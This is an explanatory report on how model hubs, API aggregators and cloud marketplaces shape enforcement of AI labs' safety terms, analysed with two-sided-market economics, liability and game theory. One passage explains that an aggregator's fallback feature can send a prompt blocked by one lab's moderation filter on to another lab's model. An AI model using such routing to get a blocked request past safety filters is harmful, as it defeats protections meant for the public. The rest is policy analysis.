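# How Model Hubs, API Aggregators and Cloud Marketplaces Affect AI Safety Incentives

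## The businesses between AI model makers and developers

Most companies that build AI products do not train their own models. They rent or download them from labs, the companies and research groups that make models, often through another business. This report calls a person or company that builds products on others' models a developer, and a business through which developers reach those models an intermediary. Intermediaries take three main forms. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a site where anyone can upload models for others to download or run. An API aggregator, such as OpenRouter, passes requests to many models through one account and one application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another. A cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock, is a catalogue of models that a cloud company sells along with its computing services.

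Labs attach conditions to their models, including safety terms, which are meant to reduce harm. For example, a lab may forbid weapons development or store conversations for a month to check for abuse. A lab that sells directly writes the terms, sees the traffic and can close accounts. When it sells through an intermediary, those jobs are split among different companies, and it is not obvious who enforces the terms. The contracts usually require the developer to comply and allow both the intermediary and the lab to cut the developer off. Whether either does so depends on what it can see and what it stands to lose.

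### One request

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that runs on Claude, a family of models from the lab Anthropic, and reaches Claude through OpenRouter. When a customer types a question, the assistant sends it to OpenRouter with the company's key, a password that identifies its account. As OpenRouter explains in its routing guide, the request then needs both a model and an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells the answers. The developer normally names the model, and OpenRouter picks a provider that offers it from a pool of more than 60.

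By default, OpenRouter first tries providers that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among these it favours cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens (fragments of text, on average a little shorter than a word) is nine times as likely to get the request first as one that charges $3. The provider may be the lab itself or a cloud company. In one of the guide's examples, a developer sends requests for an OpenAI model to OpenAI first and to Microsoft's Azure cloud if OpenAI fails. Up to three businesses can therefore stand between the customer and the lab: the developer, the aggregator and the cloud company.

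Developers can also give OpenRouter a list of backup models, which it tries in order when the first returns an error. Errors include moderation flags as well as downtime and rate limits, so a prompt that one lab's filter stops can go on to another lab's model. OpenRouter offers the feature for reliability, but it also means that a prompt is blocked only if the filter for every model on the list stops it.

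Labs get less information about customers who reach their models through an intermediary. OpenRouter tries to tell the lab which country a request comes from but does not guarantee that it is correct. Some products remove such details deliberately. The search company DuckDuckGo, which offers a chat service that uses several labs' models, removes users' IP addresses, so requests reach Anthropic or OpenAI as though DuckDuckGo had sent them. If a lab detects an abusive user in that traffic, it has no individual account to close.

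Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), developers must read and accept the separate terms of every model they use and bind their own customers to them. Developers are "solely responsible" for violations. OpenRouter may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone has broken or may break a model's terms, or if the model's provider asks it to. A developer who loses access to a model must take the matter up with the provider. OpenRouter may also screen prompts but is not obliged to. Its terms with developers thus give it wide power to enforce a lab's safety terms but no duty to do so. The law adds a few duties, such as reporting apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenRouter's obligations to a lab depend on the contract between them.

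Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required any "model-access intermediary platform" to get OpenAI's review and approval before giving others direct access to OpenAI models. Applications that only build a model into their features are exempt. The policy doesn't list criteria for approval, so it is unclear how much enforcement OpenAI expects from these platforms in return, but it could require some as a condition of approval.

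### One download

A lab distributes an open-weight model differently, by releasing its trained parameters, or weights, as files that anyone can download and run. The lab uploads the files to Hugging Face, which scans every file for malware each time the uploader saves a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The lab can also require developers to request access before they download the model, which Hugging Face then calls a gated model. A developer copies the files to a computer it owns or rents and connects its product to that machine. End users' prompts then go to the developer's machine, so neither Hugging Face nor the lab sees them.

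A malware scanner looks for code that would harm the computer that opens the file. It does not assess what people might do with the model. Gorwa and Veale's study of how hubs police uploads, *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), points out that a hub often cannot see the data used to train a model either. Illegal material that the model has memorised may be discovered only after many people are using the model.

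A hub can stop offering a model for download, but it cannot recall copies that people have already made. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model could stay up with more warnings and without the one-click demo. Staff eventually blocked all access to it.

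### What each business sells, sees and can switch off

Hugging Face hosts public models for free. According to Hugging Face's *Billing*, it earns money from subscriptions, private storage (a base price of $18 per terabyte per month above an allowance) and renting out computing power. OpenRouter instead takes a percentage of what developers spend. Developers buy credits in advance, and OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists a fee of 5.5% of each purchase on the standard plan and 8% on the business plan. Developers who use their own key from an inference provider pay OpenRouter nothing on the first $25,000 of usage each month and 5% of the list price above that.

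DigitalOcean, one of the smaller cloud companies, offers a simple version of the arrangement. According to its *Inference Pricing*, it bills customers for both open-source and commercial models at rates in line with each provider's published prices, takes payment in advance, and suspends access when the balance runs out. It charges separately for storing the weights of models that customers import.

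| | Model hub | API aggregator | Cloud marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sells** | Hosting and discovery of models; private storage; computing | One account and one connection to many models; automatic switching between providers | Access to models alongside other cloud services |
| **Earns from** | Subscriptions, storage and computing | A percentage of what developers spend | Model usage, storage and computing |
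| **Files it can see** | Every file that users upload | Files that developers attach to requests | Models and data that customers store with it |
| **Prompts it can see** | Only those sent to models that run on or through the hub | All of them in transit; it keeps few | Those that its own machines process, within the limits of its contracts |
| **Identities and payments it can see** | Account details, access requests, card payments for paid services | The developer's account and payments; seldom the end user | The customer's account and bill; seldom the end user |
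| **Can switch off** | A model's page, a demo or an account, but no copy already downloaded | A key, an account, or one developer's access to one model | Access to a model, or the customer's account |

An aggregator can check prompts without storing them. OpenRouter always records metadata, such as the length of a request and the time it took. With a few exceptions, it stores the text only if the developer opts in, and it gives a 1% discount in return for permission to use that text. It also looks for child sexual abuse material in requests as they pass through, even those from customers who have asked for no storage, and sorts a small anonymous sample of prompts by subject. An aggregator that works this way can stop a plainly illegal request, but without stored text it is harder to catch misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests.

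It may also know little about who the developer is. A developer may need only an email address or other contact information to register, and can pay by card through the payments company Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase.

A hub can identify the account that uploaded a model, but it relies partly on the public to find problems with the model. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes how users can report a model for an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion. Hugging Face's sanctions include removing content and suspending accounts, according to a copy of its content policy captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies.

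One company can do more than one of these jobs. Hugging Face also works as an aggregator. According to its *Pricing and Billing*, it forwards requests for more than 200 models to outside inference providers without a markup. Its AWS Marketplace listing shows that customers can pay for its services through an Amazon cloud account. An intermediary's ability to enforce a term therefore depends on which job it is doing for a given developer. Hugging Face can stop a request that it is forwarding, but it cannot stop a model running on someone else's laptop.

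These businesses are large. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced an agreement to buy the hub, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. These totals are rough, since Hugging Face's documentation lists fewer models (over 2 million) and three times as many datasets as Huang does. Both model counts are still far higher than in August 2023, when Gorwa and Veale found just over 300,000 model repositories on the site. When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to Stripe in August 2026, it reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 400 models and more than 10 million developers and companies as customers. Amazon (Bedrock), Microsoft (Foundry) and Google (Google Cloud) run the main cloud catalogues, and all three also make their own models.

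That overlap affects whose rules apply. DataRobot's *AI Policy*, which lists the terms behind each model the software company resells, points users of Amazon's Nova models on Bedrock to Amazon's own service terms and acceptable use policy. Amazon is both the lab and the marketplace for these models, so it is easy to decide who should enforce the rules, but it is harder when Amazon sells a model from Anthropic.

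### Kinds of safety term

The simplest safety terms ban particular uses. OpenAI, for example, prohibits using its services to develop weapons. To enforce a ban, someone has to look at what people ask the model to do, or find out about violations afterwards.

An identity check limits who may use a model, whatever they want it for. Some labs refuse users in certain countries or users who act for certain organisations. OpenRouter forbids its customers to reach these labs' models through proxies or virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. An intermediary is well placed to apply these restrictions if it has good account records, but not if it knows only a customer's email address.

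A required safeguard is one that the developer must build into its product. In *🚩 Report*, a Hugging Face employee who posts as no-mad wrote to the owner of an app on the site after several complaints and asked for "some guardrails" to prevent uploads of illegal content. Hugging Face noticed the problem and threatened consequences, but the app's owner had to add the guardrails.

Monitoring means recording or inspecting use to detect abuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers of two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Other companies' products pass this requirement on to their users. The code editor Zed has agreements with its model providers that they will store nothing, except for models whose provider insists on retention for safety,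 including some from Anthropic. OpenRouter labels such services "Safety Retention" and lets developers exclude them, but developers who do so lose access to any model offered only on those terms.

Other labs can compete on how they monitor customers. When Axios reported on Anthropic's rule in August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system that would send the company a narrow warning signal about patterns of misuse and leave the prompts with the customer. Customers get the same protection with less intrusion if this works as well as stored logs. If it doesn't, developers who dislike monitoring still have a reason to move to the lab that monitors them less closely.

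### Two-sided markets

Economists call a market two-sided when a platform serves two groups and the number in each affects the platform's value to the other. Algorithmia, an early AI marketplace that Gorwa and Veale describe, is a small example. It opened in Seattle in 2013, let outside programmers upload algorithms, and took a fee whenever a customer's software called one. By 2018 the business press credited it with over 60,000 developers and 4,500 algorithms. Each new algorithm made the marketplace more useful to developers, who in turn enlarged the market for the people who wrote algorithms.

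Losing one group can also drive away the other. If a strict safety term drives developers away from an intermediary, labs have less reason to sell there, and more developers may leave because there are fewer models. If enforcement is lax, a lab that loses patience can withdraw its models, which makes the platform less useful to developers. An intermediary that sets its prices to attract one group also has to consider how its rules will affect each group.

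The strength of these effects depends on how many platforms each group uses. A developer who relies on one platform is single-homing, and one who uses several at once is multi-homing. The terms refer to platforms, not models, so a developer who reaches 400 models through a single OpenRouter account is still single-homing among aggregators and would have to find another route if OpenRouter closed the account. That may not take long. Software written for OpenAI's own service can work with OpenRouter after a change to one web address, and if a rival aggregator copies the same format, the developer can switch to it just as easily.

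Labs can also single-home (distribute through one platform) or multi-home (distribute through several). Microsoft held an exclusive licence to the technology behind OpenAI's models until a revised agreement in April 2026 made it non-exclusive (SiliconANGLE, 2026), leaving OpenAI freer to make similar deals with other companies. Wider distribution brings a lab more customers, but the lab also has to check enforcement at more companies.

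An intermediary's effect on safety depends on three things. The first is whether it gains by enforcing a term, once the fees it would lose are weighed against the trouble it would avoid. The second is whether it has the leverage to enforce the term, meaning that others would be worse off refusing it than complying. The third is whether enforcement on one platform reduces the harm or banned users carry on by another route.

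## Working out what an intermediary gains and loses by enforcing a safety term

An intermediary that enforces a safety term may lose developers who dislike the term. The size of the loss depends on how much those developers are worth to the business. Economists have studied this worth mainly through the prices platforms charge, and their models also help explain the rules platforms set.

### How a platform sets its prices

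Much of the theory goes back to a 2003 paper by the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole. Schmalensee (2014), in *An Instant Classic*, describes their basic model, in which a single platform connects buyers with sellers and charges both sides for each transaction. Raising the price to one side drives some of its members away. The number of transactions depends on the number of buyers multiplied by the number of sellers, so the platform's profit is

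profit = (price to buyers + price to sellers − cost per transaction) × buyers × sellers

The platform has to decide both the total price and how to split it between the two sides. Suppose each developer makes one transaction with each lab, and each transaction costs the platform $2. The number of developers who join is 10 minus the price they pay per transaction in dollars, and the number of labs is 4 minus theirs. If the platform charges each side $3, it attracts seven developers and one lab and earns $28. If it charges developers $6 and labs nothing, the total price is the same, but it attracts four of each and earns $64, the most it can make. Labs join for free because even a small charge would drive many of them away and leave developers with little to buy.

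Schmalensee (2011), in *Why is Platform Pricing Generally Highly Skewed?*, used demand of this kind to show that a platform may do best by charging one side nothing if the two sides differ enough in what they will pay. Shopping malls, for example, often give shoppers free parking at a loss and earn their money from the stores.

Prices have this effect because neither side considers how its joining benefits the other. Someone buying a razor thinks about the price of blades because the same person pays for both. A developer deciding whether to join a platform has no such reason to think about what the labs gain. The platform does have a reason, because it can charge the labs for access to more developers.

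Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, which came out in a journal the following year, modelled platforms that can charge people for joining. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Hoàng (2026), in *Pricing and investment by a two-sided monopoly platform*, restate Armstrong's pricing rule for a platform with no competitors. If individual transactions cost the platform nothing, its most profitable price for developers is

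p₁ = c₁ − θ₂N₂ + φ₁′(N₁)N₁

The symbols have these meanings:

- p₁ is the price a developer pays to join.
- c₁ is the cost of serving one more developer.
- θ₂ is what one more developer is worth to each lab, and N₂ is the number of labs. Multiplied together, they give what one more developer is worth to all the labs.
- N₁ is the number of developers, and φ₁(N₁) is the benefit, after paying the price, that the platform must offer to attract that many.
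- φ₁′(N₁) is how much better the offer must be to attract one more developer. Since everyone gets the better offer, the platform multiplies this by N₁.

The last part of the formula is the markup from market power. The middle part is a discount for developers. When another developer joins, the platform can charge each lab θ₂ more without losing any labs, so it is willing to lower the developer's price by the total extra it can charge them. The price for labs follows the same rule with the subscripts swapped.

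Suppose a developer costs $10 a month to serve, each of 20 labs gains $1 a month from having one more developer on the platform, and the markup is $6 a month. The best price is $10 − $20 + $6, or −$4 a month. The platform would pay developers to join, perhaps with free credits. If it can't do that, it will probably let them join for free.

### From low prices to lax terms

A safety term affects developers much as a price does. Suppose an identity check takes up time worth $5 a month to each developer. In Armstrong's model, this discourages developers as much as a $5 price increase, but the platform doesn't receive the $5. To keep the same number of developers, it would have to cut its price by $5. If the price is already zero and can't go lower, the platform loses some developers instead, along with the $20 a month that each was worth to the labs. A platform that offers large discounts to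 attract developers therefore also loses a lot when they leave, so it is likely to offer them lax terms as well as low prices.

This extends Armstrong's model, which covers prices, not safety rules, and the result depends on what the labs want. If labs gain only from developers who have passed the check, enforcing the check makes the platform more valuable to the labs, and the platform can charge them for that. A single lab may be enough to change the platform's calculation. Rochet and Tirole considered "marquee" buyers, whose presence makes a platform more attractive to sellers. In most versions of their model, a platform with marquee buyers charges sellers more and buyers less. By the same reasoning, a lab with a model that developers badly want could ask for better treatment, including enforcement of its terms.

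Rochet and Tirole later described a "seesaw principle", by which a change that raises the price on one side tends to lower it on the other. Schmalensee notes that the principle is not general and does not hold in Armstrong's model, so developers who put up with a strict term can't count on lower prices whenever labs pay more for it.

Free access does not always mean lax terms, either. *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets* (Choi and Jeon, 2022) studies design choices that help one side of a market and hurt the other, such as how much privacy an ad-funded service gives its users. As Moraga-González and colleagues summarise the result, a monopoly platform's design favours users too much if it can set any price for them, but too little if it has to let them in free. One reason is that a platform that has to let users in free cannot charge them for a better design. The link between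 low prices and lax terms is therefore more reliable for an intermediary that earns money from developers' use than for one that gives them free access and earns its money elsewhere.

Platforms can also spend too little on safety measures that their own members value. Moraga-González and colleagues compare a monopoly platform's spending with the level that would be best for the platform and its members together. The monopoly always spends too little on improvements that make dealings between its two sides more valuable. It may spend too much on one side, but never on both, when improvements benefit members regardless of who else joins, as identity verification does. Their calculation leaves out harm to people who don't use the platform. A platform has even less reason to prevent misuse that harms these people, because they wouldn't pay it for protection.

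### When enforcement pays

A platform gains by enforcing a safety term if

λD + fT > fρA + k

The left side is what the platform gains by enforcing the term, and the right side is what it loses, both over the same period:

- D is the harm that enforcement can be expected to prevent on the platform, in dollars.
- λ (lambda) is the share of that harm that would fall on the platform, through lawsuits, fines or lost business.
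- f is the platform's fee, as a share of what developers spend.
- T is the spending that the platform gains because enforcement makes people trust it.
- A is the spending that the term affects.
- ρ (rho) is the leaving share, the fraction of the affected spending that leaves when the platform enforces the term.
- k is the cost of enforcement, such as staff and software.

Suppose developers spend $100 million a month on models through an imaginary aggregator, which charges a 5% fee and so earns $5 million. A new identity check would affect $4 million of that spending and cost $30,000 a month to run. It would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, of which 10%, or $100,000, would otherwise fall on the aggregator. The first calculation assumes that the check attracts no new business.

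If no rival offers the same models without the check, perhaps 10% of the affected spending, or $400,000, leaves. The aggregator loses its 5% fee on that spending, which is $20,000. Running the check costs another $30,000, so enforcing the term costs $50,000 in total and saves the aggregator $100,000. It therefore enforces the term. If a lax rival is available and 80% of the spending leaves, the lost fees rise to $160,000 and the total cost to $190,000. The aggregator now does better by ignoring the term, although the harm and the cost of the check haven't changed.

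The third column below adds $2 million a month in new spending from customers who want the check.

| | No lax rival | Lax rival | Lax rival and new business from trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving share (ρ)** | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| **Harm the platform avoids (λD)** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Fees gained through trust (fT)** | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Fees lost (fρA)** | $20,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
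| **Cost of enforcement (k)** | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Net result** | $50,000 gain | $90,000 loss | $10,000 gain |

Without new business, the aggregator breaks even when 35% of the affected spending leaves. If it faces the lax rival, it needs more than $1.8 million in new spending to make enforcement worthwhile. That $1.8 million is less than 2% of what its developers already spend. The new spending could come from customers such as banks and hospitals, which might prefer an aggregator that knows who its other customers are.

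T can also include business that the aggregator would otherwise lose. If a lab threatens to withdraw a model that brings in $2 million a month unless the aggregator runs the check, keeping the model is worth $100,000 in fees, enough to change the decision. OpenAI could use its new approval requirement for intermediaries to make such a threat. But the aggregator has to believe the threat, and a lab that needs the sales may not carry it out.

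Whether enforcement is worthwhile also depends on the fee rate. If the aggregator charged 1% instead of 5%, losing 80% of the affected spending would cost it only $32,000 in fees, bringing the total cost of enforcement to $62,000. Enforcement would then be worthwhile even with a lax rival and no new business. A low fee also reduces what the aggregator can gain from trust, so it strengthens the financial case for enforcement only when the aggregator could lose more in fees than it could gain.

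These figures probably understate the cost of losing developers, because they leave out the labs and other developers who may follow. If each dollar of business lost because of the check leads to another 25 cents of lost business later, the lost fees in the lax-rival case rise from $160,000 to $200,000.

A platform can find f in its price list and estimate A and k from its records, but it has to guess the leaving share before it enforces the term. D is often the hardest to estimate, especially for rare disasters. If a disaster would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each month, the expected damage is $1 million a month. But a company worth $200 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $20,000 a month. That is less than the $30,000 cost of the check, so the company would have no financial reason to run it for that risk alone,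 even if nobody left.

The condition describes the platform's interests, which can differ from the public's even when the platform enforces the term. If abusers move to a rival, the platform avoids its share of the harm, but the victims may be no better off.

### Platforms as rule-makers

Platforms can control behaviour by means other than price. In *Platform Rules*, Boudreau and Hagiu describe platforms as "private regulators" of who gets in and what they do there. They studied Facebook, the programming-contest site TopCoder, the Tokyo property development Roppongi Hills and Harvard Business School, and found that all four combined prices with legal, technological and informational tools, among others. AI intermediaries use similar tools. A contract that bans weapons development is a legal tool, a key that the intermediary can switch off is a technological one, and OpenRouter's "Safety Retention"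 label, which shows developers which services keep their prompts, is an informational one.

*Quantity vs. Quality and Exclusion by Two-Sided Platforms* (Hagiu, 2009) models a platform where users on one side care about the average quality of members on the other side as well as their number. Such a platform may profit by excluding low-quality members who are willing to pay. Suppose 50 labs each pay a marketplace $1,000 a month, and five of them supply unreliable models. Removing those five costs the marketplace $5,000 a month in fees. If 1,000 developers will then each pay $8 more a month because the remaining models are better on average, the marketplace takes in another $8,000, for a net gain of $3,000 a month.

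This works only for the kinds of quality that customers notice and care about. Malware in a model file harms the developer who downloads it, so removing malware makes a hub more useful to developers. A model that gives good instructions for making a weapon may work well for the person who downloads it and harm somebody else. Removing it may not make the hub more attractive to its users, so T could be zero or negative. By Hagiu's argument, then, platforms have a stronger reason to protect their users than to protect the public. Hugging Face's record is consistent with this, since it scans every file for malware but in 2022 had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan. However, one case is weak evidence, and malware is easier to define than a harmful model.

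The way a platform charges can also influence its rules. *Platform Governance* (Teh, 2022) examines how platforms such as Amazon, Airbnb and eBay regulate entry by sellers, quality and search results. It finds that a platform may choose rules that lead to too much or too little competition among sellers, depending on the type of fee. The paper is about competition, not safety, but the type of fee also affects how much a platform loses by enforcing a safety term against a particular customer. An aggregator that charges 5% loses $50 a month when it closes the account of a developer who spends $1,000 a month, and $50,000 when the developer spends $1 million. With a flat $20 monthly subscription, it would lose $20 in either case. A percentage fee therefore gives an aggregator a reason to be stricter with small customers than with large ones, even though a large customer's product may reach far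 more people.

### Intermediaries as gatekeepers

Before online platforms existed, Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main authors or beneficiaries. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. An AI intermediary is in a similar position when a developer misuses a model, because it receives a small fee from the misuse but is not the main beneficiary.

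A gatekeeper needs to be able to notice misconduct and obstruct it, as an auditor can. A company that wants to sell shares to the public generally needs an auditor to sign its accounts. The auditor has a reasonable chance of noticing fraud because it examines the accounts, and it can obstruct the sale by refusing to sign. This protection fails if the fraud is too well hidden to find at a reasonable cost, or if the company can hire a less careful auditor. An aggregator has some of the same advantages because it handles every request and can refuse to pass one on. A hub has fewer once a developer has downloaded a model and no longer needs the hub.

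Even a gatekeeper capable of enforcing a safety term may not do so. Gilson (1990) considered whether lawyers could prevent clients from using lawsuits as a strategic weapon, and asked whether lawyers would want to be gatekeepers and whether clients would let them. The enforcement condition covers the same two problems. An intermediary is more willing to act if it would bear much of the harm or gain new business through trust. But its customers can make enforcement unprofitable by leaving, which the leaving share measures. Better monitoring tools would reduce k but would not make developers more willing to be monitored.

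### Making the platform pay for harm

Platforms have some incentives to stop misconduct even when they are not legally responsible for it, as Lefouili and Madio (2022) discuss in *The economics of platform liability*. A platform with a reputation for fraud may lose customers. Liability adds to these incentives by making the platform pay for some of the harm, which raises λ. In the earlier example, the aggregator bore 10% of $1 million in expected harm and did not enforce the check when it had a lax rival. If it bore 20%, enforcing the check would save it $200,000 and cost $190,000, so it would enforce. If the law also applied to the rival, the leaving share might fall too.

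Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, examine when it is useful to make a platform liable for harm caused by the firms it connects with users. In their model, some firms cause more harm than others. If the firms are fully liable and can afford to pay, there is no need to make the platform liable, because harmful firms already have to pay for the harm they cause. But if a small developer causes $1 million of harm and has only $200,000, it has little reason to worry about the other $800,000. Making the platform liable for this remainder gives the platform a reason to check firms more carefully, block harmful ones and charge more for each interaction.

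Moraga-González and colleagues use a version of Armstrong's rule that helps explain the higher prices. It includes a cost, s, that the platform pays for each dealing between members of the two sides, which reduces the discount for developers from θ₂N₂ to (θ₂ − s)N₂. In the example with 20 labs, an expected liability of 25 cents for each developer-lab pairing would reduce the discount from $20 to $15. If nothing else changed, the best price to charge a developer would rise from −$4 to $1. The higher price may deter some harmful developers, but harmless ones have to pay it too, unless the platform can tell them apart.

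Hua and Spier find that the right amount of liability depends on whether users consent to interactions, how much of the harm users take into account, and whether others can observe the platform's efforts. These conditions matter for AI because the people harmed often have no dealings with the platform. A business customer who fears bad advice from a model can avoid the platform or demand a lower price. Someone who receives a fraudulent message written with the model cannot put pressure on the platform in this way, so the case for liability is stronger for harm to people in that position.

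Liability can also change which products get made. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2025) models a platform that sells both original products and copies that infringe intellectual property. Making the platform liable for the copies can raise or lower its commission, depending on how screening affects the number of transactions. It can also encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how strongly each side benefits from the other's presence. When it discourages innovation, the platform, innovators, imitators and buyers are all worse off. Under other conditions in the model, liability raises total welfare.

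These results don't transfer directly to safety terms. In Jeon and colleagues' model, innovators benefit when the platform removes copies of their products, and that may bring more of them to the platform. A small lab has to go through a safety check but gains little from it, because the check protects strangers. But the model also leaves out the harm to strangers that a safety term is meant to prevent, so it could understate the benefits of liability.

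### Removing too much

A common objection to liability is that platforms will protect themselves by removing harmless users and content as well as harmful ones. They would do this because a platform loses only its fee when it closes an account, while the developer and its customers may lose much more.

Suppose a developer spends $1,000 a month through an aggregator, which earns $50. The developer and its customers get $500 of benefit beyond what they pay. The aggregator thinks there is a 1% chance that the account will cause $10,000 of harm in a month, an expected harm of $100. If the aggregator is liable for all of that harm, it will close the account, because it saves $100 and loses only its $50 fee. But closing the account gives up $550 of total benefit to avoid $100 of expected harm.

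In this example, the aggregator would make the best overall decision if it paid for about 9% of the harm, which is its share of the benefit ($50 out of $550). The best share rises with the cost of enforcement, because the aggregator pays all of it. If finding and closing such an account cost $100, the best share would be 23%. A court could not calculate this for every account, but the example shows why full liability can lead to too much removal and no liability to too little. The example assumes that the developer cannot switch to another provider. If it can switch easily, closing the account does less damage to a harmless developer but is also less effective at stopping a harmful one.

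The type of liability matters too. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) compares strict liability, under which a platform pays for harm however careful it was, with negligence, under which it pays only if it was not careful enough. Negligence should lead to less over-removal, since a platform that has done the required checks doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains. But it gives the platform less reason to consider the harm its growth causes. Hua and Spier point out that as more people use a platform, it earns more from advertising and data, but the harm also increases.

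Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, reject the idea that liability inevitably discourages legitimate activity. They argue that courts and lawmakers have relied on outdated economics that overlooks the money platforms make from bad actors and the possibility of automated monitoring. Automation weakens the argument that checking everyone is too expensive, but it would reduce over-removal only if it were also accurate. The fully liable aggregator above would still close the $1,000 account unless its monitoring could show that the expected harm was less than $50.

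## Judging whether the term will hold when developers can go elsewhere

The imaginary aggregator's identity check paid for itself when developers moved 10% of the affected spending elsewhere, but lost money when a lax rival raised that share to 80%. To predict whether a safety term will last, an intermediary has to consider where its developers could go and what its rivals are likely to do.

### Five questions about leverage

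Five questions give a rough idea of how much leverage an intermediary has over developers:

1. Do developers use only this intermediary?
2. Can they buy the same model directly from the lab?
3. Can they get a comparable model on laxer terms, including by downloading one?
4. Can the intermediary see when someone breaks the term?
5. Does it depend on a company upstream that demands enforcement?

The first three help predict the share of developers who will leave. A developer with accounts at two aggregators can avoid one aggregator's identity check by sending its requests through the other. A developer with one account has to open a second and test it, and may decide that the check is less trouble. Either developer can also avoid the check by buying directly from the lab, unless the lab requires the same check of all its customers.

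Whether another model is comparable depends on the task. A company that sorts customer emails can choose among dozens of models, while one that needs the best available programming model may have only two or three choices. A developer can avoid almost any monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, but must then pay for machines and the staff to maintain them.

Even developers with nowhere else to go may ignore a term if the intermediary can't tell when they break it. An aggregator can check the prompts that pass through it for requests to write malware, but it can't easily tell whether a developer checks its users' ages, because that happens inside the developer's product.

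Upstream pressure, such as a lab's threat to withdraw its models, can make a term hold even when developers could otherwise avoid it. This threat is more believable when the lab also sells directly to developers, because it then loses less by withdrawing. A "yes" to the second question therefore gives the lab more leverage over the intermediary, even though it leaves the intermediary with less leverage over developers.

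### Who holds power in a bottleneck

Armstrong's work on two-sided markets suggests that an intermediary often lacks power over developers who use no other intermediary. In what Armstrong called a "competitive bottleneck", each member of one side uses a single platform, while members of the other side use several. Mobile phone networks are a standard example. Most people subscribe to one network, so anyone who wants to call them has to go through it. The network can charge other networks a high price to complete those calls, but it has to compete for subscribers, and may offer them cheap phones.

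If each developer used one aggregator and labs sold through all of them, each aggregator would be the only route to its own developers. It could use that position to ask labs for better prices or resist their requests for strict enforcement. But it would still have to compete with other aggregators for developers, and lax terms are one way to attract them. It would have leverage over developers who had already joined only to the extent that moving was difficult or expensive.

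A platform has more power over developers when it is the only route to a model they want. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted the inference providers for each model on OpenRouter in late 2025. Most closed models had only one, usually the lab that made them. Another 30 had two, and most of these were OpenAI models sold by both OpenAI and Microsoft. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten providers. This suggests that the lab usually controls access to a closed model. If the lab imposes a term wherever it sells the model, an intermediary can enforce that term with little risk of losing developers to rivals.

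### Two aggregators and one check

Suppose two aggregators, both identical to the one in the example, must each decide whether to run the check. If only one does, 80% of its affected spending, or $3.2 million a month, moves to the other, which earns an extra $160,000 in fees. Let P be the penalty for not running the check, meaning the total an aggregator can expect to lose each month through lawsuits, fines and lost business as a result. The table shows the result for one aggregator, compared with a month in which neither runs the check and there is no penalty.

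| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggregator is strict** | −$50,000 | −$190,000 |
| **Aggregator is lax** | $160,000 − P | −P |

In the earlier example, the aggregator would have borne $100,000 of harm without the check, so let P be $100,000. If its rival is strict, an aggregator gains $60,000 by being lax and loses $50,000 by being strict. If its rival is lax, it loses $100,000 by being lax and $190,000 by being strict. Each aggregator does better by being lax whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses $100,000, although each would lose only $50,000 if both ran the check.

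A larger penalty can change the outcome. If its rival is lax, an aggregator does better by being strict when P exceeds $190,000. If its rival is strict, P has to exceed $210,000, because it must outweigh both the $160,000 the aggregator could gain by being lax and the $50,000 that strictness costs. Above $210,000, strictness is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. Between $190,000 and $210,000, each aggregator does best by doing the opposite of the other.

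These are expected penalties, so if a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching a lax aggregator each month, and the fine is the only penalty, the fine has to be more than $2.1 million. A lab could also provide part of the penalty. If P is already $100,000, the lab needs to threaten each aggregator with the loss of another $110,000 in fees. At a 5% fee, it could do this by threatening to withdraw a model on which each aggregator's developers spend just over $2.2 million a month, provided it can tell whether the aggregators run the check.

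In the table, P is a fixed sum, but an aggregator that gains its rival's departing customers may also face lawsuits involving them. Suppose the penalty grows in proportion to affected spending. If only one aggregator is lax, it has 1.8 times as much of this spending as before and pays 1.8P. If P is $150,000, it pays $270,000 and earns $160,000 in extra fees, for a loss of $110,000. It would do better to be strict and lose $50,000. But if its rival is lax, it loses $150,000 by being lax too and $190,000 by being strict. Each aggregator now does best by copying the other, so they could both settle on being strict or both on being lax. This happens whenever P is between about $117,000 and $190,000.

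Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, reach a similar result for two vehicle-inspection stations that can test honestly or pass cars that should fail. Their model also has a penalty for cheating that grows with the number of customers. The stations always end up behaving alike (unless they choose at random), and both would earn more if both were honest. But when the penalty is in a middle range, each station cheats if it expects the other to. In such a market, a regulator might change both firms' behaviour without raising the penalty, by convincing each that the other will comply.

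### When developers take their other business with them

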